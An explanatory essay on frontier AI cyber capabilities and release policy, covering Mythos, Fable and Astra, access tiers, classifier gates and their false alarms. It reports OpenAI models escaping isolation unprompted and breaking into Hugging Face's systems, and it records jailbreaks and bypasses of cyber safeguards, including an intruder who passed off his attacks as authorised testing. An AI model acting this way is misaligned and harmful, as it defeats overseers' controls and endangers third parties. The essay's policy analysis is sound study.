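# Do dangerous AI capabilities come with general capability, and do they justify restricting release?

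## Hazardous capabilities and the ways of releasing a model

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build them to write software, reason through hard problems and work for long stretches without supervision. Some of these models have hazardous capabilities, meaning skills that someone could misuse to do large-scale harm. The best-documented example in 2026 is breaking into computers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this and that the skills "emerged as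 a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

That announcement raises a question of fact, whether dangerous skills arrive along with general skill, and a question of policy, whether this justifies keeping a model from the public. Someone can accept the factual claim and still reject the policy. If hacking skill comes with general skill, then every company that improves its general models will get it too, including companies that publish their models for anyone to download. One developer's restraint then delays public access to that skill and perhaps does nothing else. The delay may help if defenders use it to fix software, but it may do almost no good if the restriction keeps the model from the people who would do the fixing. A developer might also be able to release the model and block only its dangerous uses.

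If dangerous capabilities do not come with general capability, that would not settle whether to restrict release either. A company that had deliberately trained its model to hack would still have to decide who gets the model, though it would know how to avoid the problem next time.

### From a flaw to an attack

A hypothetical dental clinic lets patients book appointments on its website. The program behind the site sets aside enough memory for a name of 64 characters, but the programmer forgot to make it reject longer ones. The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw that could let someone make the software misbehave. On most days it has no effect, but a patient who accidentally pastes in a whole paragraph may crash the site, because the extra characters overwrite memory that the program needs for something else.

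An exploit is a working method of using such a flaw to gain access or control. Suppose someone studies the program and finds that the spill reaches the spot where the computer keeps the location of its next instruction. They write a "name" whose extra characters replace that location with another, and the clinic's server starts running a program of their choice. Security specialists call this arbitrary code execution, and it is the most serious result an exploit can have. The clinic has still lost nothing at this point. The attack is the whole sequence of steps that does the damage, in which the intruder looks around the server, finds an administrator's password, uses it to reach the patient records, copies them, locks the originals and demands a ransom.

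Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of exploits and join those blocks into complete attacks.

If the clinic's software supplier is conscientious, it does much of the same work as the intruder. Its engineers read the code, notice the missing check and build the exploit against a test copy to learn how serious the flaw is. Then they add a line that rejects long names. Building the exploit can change their assessment of a flaw. Carlini and colleagues describe one in the operating system FreeBSD that a reader of the code might have dismissed, because a standard protection should have blocked any use of it. Only the attempt to exploit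 the flaw revealed that the protection was missing at that point. The skill is called dual-use because it serves both attackers and defenders. Fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes, are an earlier example. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but Carlini and colleagues now consider them a critical part of defence.

Who benefits depends on timing. A flaw that the supplier does not yet know about is called a zero-day, and the clinic has no fix to install. Once a fix is published, attackers can use it to find the flaw, and every clinic that has not installed the fix remains exposed. Flaws that already have a fix are called N-days, and they account for a large share of real-world harm. A model that writes exploits quickly therefore leaves everyone else less time to update.

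Testers usually measure these skills in artificial settings. In a capture-the-flag task, a model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out many steps in sequence, much as the clinic's intruder did. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists reasons for caution about the scores, including that a model may have seen the published solution to a capture-the-flag task during training and that a cyber range may have no defenders fighting back.

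### Three meanings of "emerge"

The word "emerged" in Anthropic's account can carry three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

It can mean that nobody trained the model for the skill, so that hacking came as a by-product. Outsiders cannot check this because they cannot inspect the training. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay published four days after the announcement, guesses the opposite, that Anthropic put the model through reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and the training strengthens whatever worked. Hacking suits the method because a computer can check automatically whether a break-in succeeded. The essay presents this only as a suspicion, but Anthropic's word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that the model learned the skill from related training. A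 model that has practised debugging heavily has practised much of what an exploit writer does, whether or not anyone at the company thought of it as security training.

"Emerged" can also mean that the skill appeared suddenly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, but in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Whether that counts as sudden depends partly on what is measured. Consider a hypothetical exploit that takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others, completes about 3% of its attempts (0.7^10). At 95% per step, it completes about 60%. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in completed exploits, and a tester who counted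 only completed exploits would have had little warning.

The remaining claim is that nobody can remove a model's hacking ability without damaging its general skill. Carlini and colleagues come close to this when they write that the same improvements make the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. The claim does not follow from hacking being a by-product, because whether a developer intended a skill does not determine whether it can be removed. The Frontier Model Forum describes methods for unlearning particular capabilities as still largely experimental. Ordinary safety training is more mature, but it changes how a model responds to requests and leaves the underlying ability in place.

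These differences affect decisions about release. If a dangerous skill appears without being trained for, rival developers' models will probably acquire it too. If it appears suddenly, the developer may not discover it until the model is finished and close to launch. But the choice is hard because the skill can't be separated from the model's useful abilities, since a developer that could remove only the hacking ability would release the rest.

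### Who gets the model

A developer has more choices than release or no release. The options below run from the narrowest to the widest.

| Option | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Organisations that the developer selects | Yes, by ending their access |
| Gated public access | Anyone, but with dangerous uses blocked for most people | Yes, and the developer can also tighten or loosen the gate |
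| Ordinary public access | Anyone, under the same safeguards for all | Yes, by limiting or withdrawing the service |
| Open weights | Anyone, on their own computers | No |

Restricted release covers any limit on who may use a model or which of its abilities they may use. Even the narrowest version carries some risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

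Mythos Preview went to vetted partners through a programme named Project Glasswing. Later in the year, OpenAI chose gated public access for its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the arrangement. The public gets a model trained to refuse harmful requests, along with safeguard classifiers, which are separate systems that screen exchanges and block those they classify as dangerous. Refusals are stricter for accounts that look risky. A small group of testers gets the advanced cyber abilities first, and more defenders follow through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Opening blocked abilities to vetted users in this way is called trusted access.

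Access restrictions also block some legitimate users. According to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to secure their systems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that applicants can fabricate credentials during vetting, and that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements, which would leave them without the model's help.

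When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by its training, anyone who has them can run the model without asking the developer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that the developer cannot recall the weights once they are public. Users can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further, which is cheap, and licence terms that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. For these reasons, they want developers to release a model's weights only after credible evidence that its risks are manageable, but they reject a blanket choice between open and closed models.

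Reversing a release does not undo what people have already done with the model, though. An exploit or a fix that someone wrote with it still works after the developer closes their account. If someone steals a copy of a closed model's weights, the developer loses control over them just as it would by publishing them.

### The harm that a release adds

Judging any of these options requires estimating the release's marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer releases the model minus the expected harm if it does not. This depends on what existing tools and models already allow. A model that finds the clinic's missing check adds almost no risk if a free scanner already finds it, but adds a lot if the job used to take a specialist a month and the model does it overnight for anybody. Researchers can estimate part of the marginal risk with a controlled trial, in which one group works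 with the model and another with search engines and ordinary tools.

Whether a capability counts as hazardous depends heavily on the baseline. Amazon's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum records it, counts only the help a model gives beyond what other public research and tools provide. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a kind of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it at that scale or cost without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021.

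Once several companies have similar models, these two baselines can give different results. All the models may look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, while the newest may add very little compared with a rival already on sale. A 2021 baseline helps to show whether frontier AI as a whole has made large-scale harm easier, but not whether holding back one particular model would prevent any harm.

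### How safety frameworks use thresholds

Most large developers have written policies for what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Their main tool is the capability threshold, a description of something a model can do that obliges the company to act. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine use capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and eleven cover the security of model weights.

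For cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum finds that the thresholds cluster around two situations, one where a model gives people with little expertise significant help in carrying out sophisticated attacks, and one where a model conducts an entire attack with no human involved. The details vary. Meta, for instance, asks whether a model could automatically break into a company-sized network that follows best security practice.

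OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can either build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. At that level OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

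A capability threshold applies whether the developer trained a skill on purpose or got it as a by-product, so the developer can follow its framework without settling what "emerged" means.

The thresholds leave much to judgement, however. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have no agreed measure of "significant" help. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI slowed development of Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, and added safeguards. It then concluded that the model had reached that level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in the same weeks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

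Anthropic has also changed its rules. Its original policy matched each level of capability to required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic issued a substantially updated version of the policy in February 2026, about six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. California's Senate Bill 53 now places some limits on developers' freedom to write their own rules. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, explain how they define and assess their thresholds, and comply with what they have published.

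### Timeline, 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners.
- 28 May: OpenAI (2026) publishes a framework that links its safety practices to Californian and EU rules.
- June: Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5, a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks by the account in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.
- 12 June: A government order, rather than a developer's own choice, imposes a restriction.
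- 7 August: OpenAI slows work on Astra over its possible cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- 18 August: News breaks that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework.
- 28 August: OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident.
- 1 September: OpenAI places Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity.
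- 3 September: OpenAI releases the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra, with the launch notes in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).
- 18 November: OpenAI describes its controls for research, internal use and public release in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

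## The case for withholding a model

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. They first spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour in case it damaged internal systems, which they had not done with any earlier model. Researchers then tested it on real software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives the resulting cyber findings as the main reason for not releasing the model to the public.

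### What Anthropic found

The launch statement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports thousands of serious flaws that the model found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

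Using the model took little expertise. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked it one evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. One of the Linux exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

Outsiders could check only a little of this at the time, because software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic would not describe the rest. The programmer Simon Willison checked one by searching OpenBSD's public code, where he found a recent fix among lines from 27 years ago (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The low repair rate is also an argument for caution, because if Anthropic had released the model that day, anyone could have used it to look for the unfixed flaws.

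### Why it judged release unsafe

Attackers have exploited only 5 or 6% of discovered software flaws, according to Just Security, a law and policy site, which notes that building exploits takes experts a lot of time. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* says that for about 20 years a well-funded group could probably have broken into most systems, but often the effort wasn't worth it. The high price of skilled labour has protected a lot of badly defended software, and a model that does the same work cheaply removes that protection.

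*Understanding AI* also warns that a model this good at getting around barriers might do so even when no criminal is involved and its user only wants a task finished. Coding agents often run on a user's own computer, with access to files and other software.

Anthropic withheld the model instead of releasing it with filters that blocked dangerous requests. In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026), it said it had not released the model because no company had yet built safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse.

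### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic gave the model to defenders instead. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited them all to cybersecurity work, such as searching their own code for flaws, testing finished programs without seeing the source code, and staging practice break-ins.

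Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, then its best public model. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose maintainers would have to handle many of the bug reports, and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

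Vetting was the main safeguard inside the programme. Anthropic monitored exchanges for signs of misuse but did not block them, because the partners needed the model to do things that a public filter would stop. In the system card, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk dual uses such as developing exploits, and ordinary dual uses such as finding flaws. For a general release, it planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk dual uses.

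On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the programme, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The roughly 200 organisations in the programme are still a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers that Anthropic estimates will likely need the most advanced cyber tools.

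### A decision outside the scaling policy

Anthropic's main safety policy did not require these restrictions. Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The version then in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems with the opportunity for high-stakes sabotage, and one for the automation of research, but none for hacking. Anthropic also concluded in the system card that catastrophic risks remained low, although this was its most restricted launch.

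These two judgements are compatible because the policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of break-ins at hospitals and banks could do enormous damage without meeting that definition.

The restriction therefore looks like a discretionary judgement about cyber harm. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*) that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available and chose the limited launch after "overwhelmingly clear" feedback from early users.

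Because Anthropic had discretion, it could act on a danger that its policy had not listed. But outsiders had no published threshold to check the decision against, and no rule for when the restriction should end or whether the next model with similar skills would get the same treatment. OpenAI at least referred to a written level in its decision on Astra five months later.

In its scaling policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument is mainly about pausing development, although it seems to count against acting alone in general. Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview internally and kept working on its successors, so withholding the model from the public set it back much less than a pause would have.

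### Older arguments for controlling access and buying time

Researchers had worked out much of the reasoning years earlier. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the model without giving them the file, which Shevlane calls structured access. This requires controls on who may do what with the model, and controls on modifying and copying it so that users can't remove the controls on use.

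A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit its uses more finely than one that publishes the model but withholds some of the information needed to run it. It can also tighten those limits later if it has misjudged the danger. Glasswing's partners, for example, used the model through cloud services and never held a copy. Shevlane gives DialoGPT as an example of withholding only some information. Microsoft researchers published this chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the chatbot without restriction, and everyone else couldn't use it even for harmless purposes.

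Structured access is a way to control a model, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) helps explain why a temporary restriction is useful. Controlling the spread of a capability gets harder as more developers can build it, so society also has to become better at living with it. A temporary restriction can give society time to adapt. The paper describes a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. For a software flaw, that means finding it, writing a fix, getting users to install the fix and checking that it holds.

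The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available to do this an "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes it as the period between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when it becomes widely accessible. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner presents using this period well as more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. If the first developer to reach a capability releases it immediately, there is almost no buffer, so her argument can support a delay, but only if people spend it preparing.

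A related proposal, differential access, would give defenders earlier or fuller access to a capability than attackers. The people who proposed it, writing in Lawfare after the Mythos announcement, were only partly satisfied with what Anthropic and OpenAI had done. They thought neither company had a concrete plan for turning that access into protection for the organisations that needed it most.

### The argument in six premises

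Put together, the case for withholding runs as follows.

1. **Hacking skill comes with general progress.** Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls the model's cyber strength "a direct result" of its broader ability.
2. **The model goes far beyond what attackers already have.** In one Firefox test, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Tests by the AI Security Institute point the same way.
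3. **Other developers will catch up soon, but have not yet.** Graham's estimate in April was six to 18 months. By late May, Cheng and colleagues expected such models to be widely available within six to 12.
4. **Defenders can use the interval.** By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, though repairs came more slowly.
5. **The restriction holds in the meantime.** Attackers do not steal the model or get in through a partner's account.
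6. **The public loses less by waiting than it gains from the attacks avoided.** The public still had Opus 4.6, which Carlini and colleagues describe as very good at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, so even a 5% rise would cost $25 billion.

The conclusion is that the developer should give the model to selected defenders and keep it from everyone else for now.

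Willison accepted this conclusion and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off", but also said that declaring a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

A simplified calculation shows how much each premise matters. Suppose the world's defenders, all using the new model, would need 24 months to repair the flaws it can find. If the developer releases it today, attackers have 24 months to exploit those flaws. Now suppose the developer withholds the model for nine months, and the selected partners make repairs at a third of the full rate. They finish three months' worth of work before attackers get the model, which leaves attackers 21 months instead of 24.

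The public has given up nine months of access to avoid three months of added attacks. Withholding is worthwhile when *h* × *s* > *b*, where *h* is the extra harm from a month of attacks, *s* is the partners' share of the full repair rate and *b* is the benefit of a month of public access. Here *s* is one third, so the extra harm from a month of attacks must be more than three times the benefit of a month of access.

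The argument fails if the model is not a large step up, because attackers then gain little from it and *h* is close to zero. It also fails if the partners repair nothing, since the attacks then arrive nine months late and last just as long. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, withholding this one gives nobody a head start. Finally, the benefits of withholding the model must outweigh the drawbacks.

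Withholding a model can prolong the danger if the model leaks early. If attackers get it after three months while the public waits for nine, they have 27 months to use it, compared with 24 under immediate release. For the first six of those months, most defenders don't have the model. In this example, the restriction has to hold for more than six of its nine months to shorten the danger. A leak to one small group would, however, do less harm per month than a release to everyone.

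The argument for withholding the model does not depend on the skill having come with general progress. That premise is mainly a reason to expect rivals to catch up, and the argument doesn't strictly require them to do so soon. If rivals were ten years away, the case for keeping the model from attackers would be at least as strong, but getting it to defenders would be less urgent.

The calculation leaves out the option of releasing the model with its dangerous uses reliably blocked, so Anthropic's case also depends on its claim that nobody could yet do this.

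### How long it was meant to last

When Anthropic restricted the model, it said its eventual goal was to release similar models safely at scale. Its launch statement also warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to AI developers with less interest in safety. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because software developers will use them to fix flaws before new code ships. They write that attackers could gain the advantage in the short run if AI developers are careless about release. The restriction was meant to protect the most important software during that transition.

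The restriction could end because Anthropic had built good enough safeguards or because other companies had released comparable models without them. Anthropic was working on the safeguards. It planned to try new ones first on an Opus model that posed less risk, and in June it said it was working as quickly as it could towards a general release. On 6 October it announced that Glasswing members would move into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which offers security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocks than the public gets.

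## The case for releasing a model and gating its dangerous uses

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic still said that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview publicly. On 9 June, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview when its safeguards are off. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it had spent the previous few months improving its safeguards and that they were now robust enough.

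The argument for this kind of release is that most uses of a model have nothing to do with breaking into computers, so withholding the whole model wastes most of its value. A developer can instead sell the general model, block its dangerous uses, and unblock them for people it has vetted. The public then loses only the blocked uses and any harmless requests the developer blocks by mistake.

In return, the developer accepts that more people can attack the model. Attackers can reach a withheld model only by stealing it or getting in through a partner, but anyone with an account can try to get past a public model's safeguards, and can keep trying until the developer notices.

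### How the gate works

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes a two-stage cyber gate. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that screens all traffic for signs of dangerous cyber work. It is trained to recognise patterns in the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model has already produced. If the probe flags an exchange, a second classifier, which is a separate language model, checks it, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange.

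A hypothetical example shows why two stages help. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 exchanges are attacks, and the probe flags 98 of them along with 5% of the harmless exchanges, or 4,995 false alarms. If the developer blocked everything the probe flagged, about 98% of the blocked exchanges would be harmless. Now suppose the second classifier confirms 95 of the attacks and clears 90% of the false alarms. The developer would then block about 500 harmless exchanges instead of 4,995. That is still about five for every attack stopped, because attacks are so rare.

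Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful cyber exchanges, then added attacks generated by its own automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model does on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can turn on the fallback to a weaker model. The fallback makes false alarms less harmful, because the user still gets a competent answer. An attacker whose request is blocked gets no more help than Opus 4.8 already gave the public.

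In a test of exploit writing, the gate flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. It probably took that long because the early steps of building an exploit look a lot like debugging. None of the attempts were disguised, so the test does not show how well the gate resists a determined attacker.

In other tests, people did try to get past it. Outside participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most of the dangerous uses at once. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute made more progress. Within a few hours, they got the model to answer single questions about attacks. After about two more days, they got it to carry out several steps of malicious work in some cases, but not to complete long tasks reliably.

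Anthropic expected the gate to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It did not expect to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. For the same reason, it requires a 30-day record of all traffic on models of this class, including traffic from business customers.

### The same model as Fable and Mythos

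Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. It has the same weights as Fable 5, but with the cyber safeguards lifted. Project Glasswing partners received it at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that Fable performed as well as Mythos in those sessions.

A developer can lift this kind of restriction for one subject at a time. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place.

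The harder decision is what to block. In a later post on Fable's safeguards, Anthropic says that it blocks prohibited uses and high-risk dual uses, much as it had planned in April, and tries to allow benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw. It also deliberately blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, and Anthropic made Fable's margin wider than those of its earlier models.

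Searching for flaws was hard to classify because defenders need it so much. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 followed the idea of marginal risk. The model could look for flaws that other widely available models would find anyway, but not for those that only Fable could find. The rule is sensible in principle but awkward to apply, since nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

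Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, has a simpler rule. Anyone can use it to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable files that they ship to customers. The supplier of the dental clinic's booking software can check the source code before release, whereas an outside attacker usually has only the compiled program. The company therefore treats searches of source code as mostly defensive and searches of compiled programs as more often offensive. Anthropic still blocks users from building exploits in both cases, and Opus 5 is much weaker at building them than Mythos 5.

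The rule fits some software badly. Anyone, including attackers, can read the source code of open-source programs such as Linux, while a hospital that wants to check a program it has bought may have only the compiled version. Anthropic still kept the rule for a stronger model, Fable 5.1, which also allows searches of source code, according to its system card.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement, but it also trains separate models for security work. In April it gave members of its vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber that refused fewer security requests. According to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, this model could analyse compiled software without the source code, a use Anthropic later blocked for the general public. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak* describes the three levels OpenAI offered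 with GPT-5.5: the ordinary model, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and a more permissive cyber version for specialists.

In August OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers of its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends as the starting point for most defenders, provides general models with safeguards suited to defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking fixes. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for cybersecurity, for authorised work such as testing exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber was the first of these models launched under this arrangement. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) linked the launch to defenders' complaints that general models were refusing many of their requests.

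In September, OpenAI set tighter limits on Astra because it was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the few testers with its full cyber abilities included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI would not name. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in one cyber evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

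GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at carrying out simulated attacks. OpenAI reports that it completed a 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in two.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it says beats Astra on most cyber tasks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports the company's figures that researchers using the model found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced fewer than a fifth as many Linux exploits, although a longer search would also raise the count. OpenAI first gave access to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to include the rest within weeks.

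OpenAI trains its Cyber models to be better at security work as well as to refuse less of it, so some of their hacking skill is deliberate. These models therefore can't be explained as a by-product of general progress. OpenAI built them for defenders and has to keep them away from everyone else. Someone who takes over a Daybreak Red account gets a model with this extra skill, rather than the public model with some of its restrictions lifted, which is what a Mythos account would give them.

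Google has also adopted this approach. Shao reports that the company's Fairwind Program lets vetted defenders use the frontier model Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber restrictions.

### What false alarms cost

Much of the burden of a gate falls on people who are not doing security work. FrontierBench is a set of 74 difficult science and engineering tasks, such as simulating physics or making code run faster on graphics chips. When Anthropic ran its models on these tasks, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of calls to the model, across 26% of attempts. Opus 5's flagged 5% of calls, across 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards flagged nothing.

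Fable scored 33.7% on the test and Opus 5 scored 44.4%, even though Anthropic considers Fable at least as capable overall. The flagged calls probably explain part of that gap, since Opus 4.8 answered them, and it scored only 18.7% by itself. The cyber classifier may not have flagged all of those calls, because some tasks involve computational biology, and at launch Fable also sent most biology requests to Opus 4.8.

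The 42% is much higher than Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions, probably because the two cover different work. The launch figure is an average over all users, including those who want help with a letter or a spreadsheet, while FrontierBench consists entirely of technical work. People who write low-level code are likely to run into the gate far more often than average.

Tightening the gate on Fable 5 lowered its performance in software engineering. After a bypass was reported in June, Anthropic relaunched the model with an additional cyber classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model before and after on a software engineering test. The new classifier reduced Fable's score by roughly ten points to 54.8%, which removed about half of its lead over the weaker Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3%. Fable's results on tasks from other professions barely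 changed.

Gating also makes a model harder for outsiders to evaluate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench, which gives a model a compiled program and asks it to write new source code that behaves the same way. An attacker without the source code would also take apart a compiled program to look for flaws, which may explain the high rate.

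Anthropic has since reduced these drawbacks. Opus 5 triggers far fewer false alarms, and Anthropic reports that its classifiers catch nearly the same share of harmful requests as Fable 5's. Part of the improvement comes from a looser rule, which allows searches of source code that Fable 5 would have blocked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the gated version of the company's newest model scores 74.6% on a scientific benchmark and the ungated version 75.3%. The difference is small, but it comes from a different test and is little evidence about low-level programming.

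OpenAI's gate has similar drawbacks. The company warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Fried. In OpenAI's own apps, the user may be asked to review the flagged action, but in other companies' software built on the model, the task stops.

### A request does not reveal who sent it

Better classifiers can reduce false alarms, but they can't recover information that a request doesn't contain. Suppose two people send a model the same request, to test whether a dental clinic's server can be broken into. The clinic has hired one of them, and the other wants to steal its patient records. A classifier that is given only that request has to treat both people the same way.

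*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case, investigated by the security firm OALABS Research, in which an intruder with little skill used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The models supplied much of the technical knowledge he lacked. He presented the work as authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and none of these flags stopped him for long.

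Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent, not that safeguards are useless. The case is also weaker evidence about Fable's gate than it might seem. The intruder used two models from late 2025, and Anthropic notes that even the later Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. He got past the models' own refusals but did not face a separate system built to stop him.

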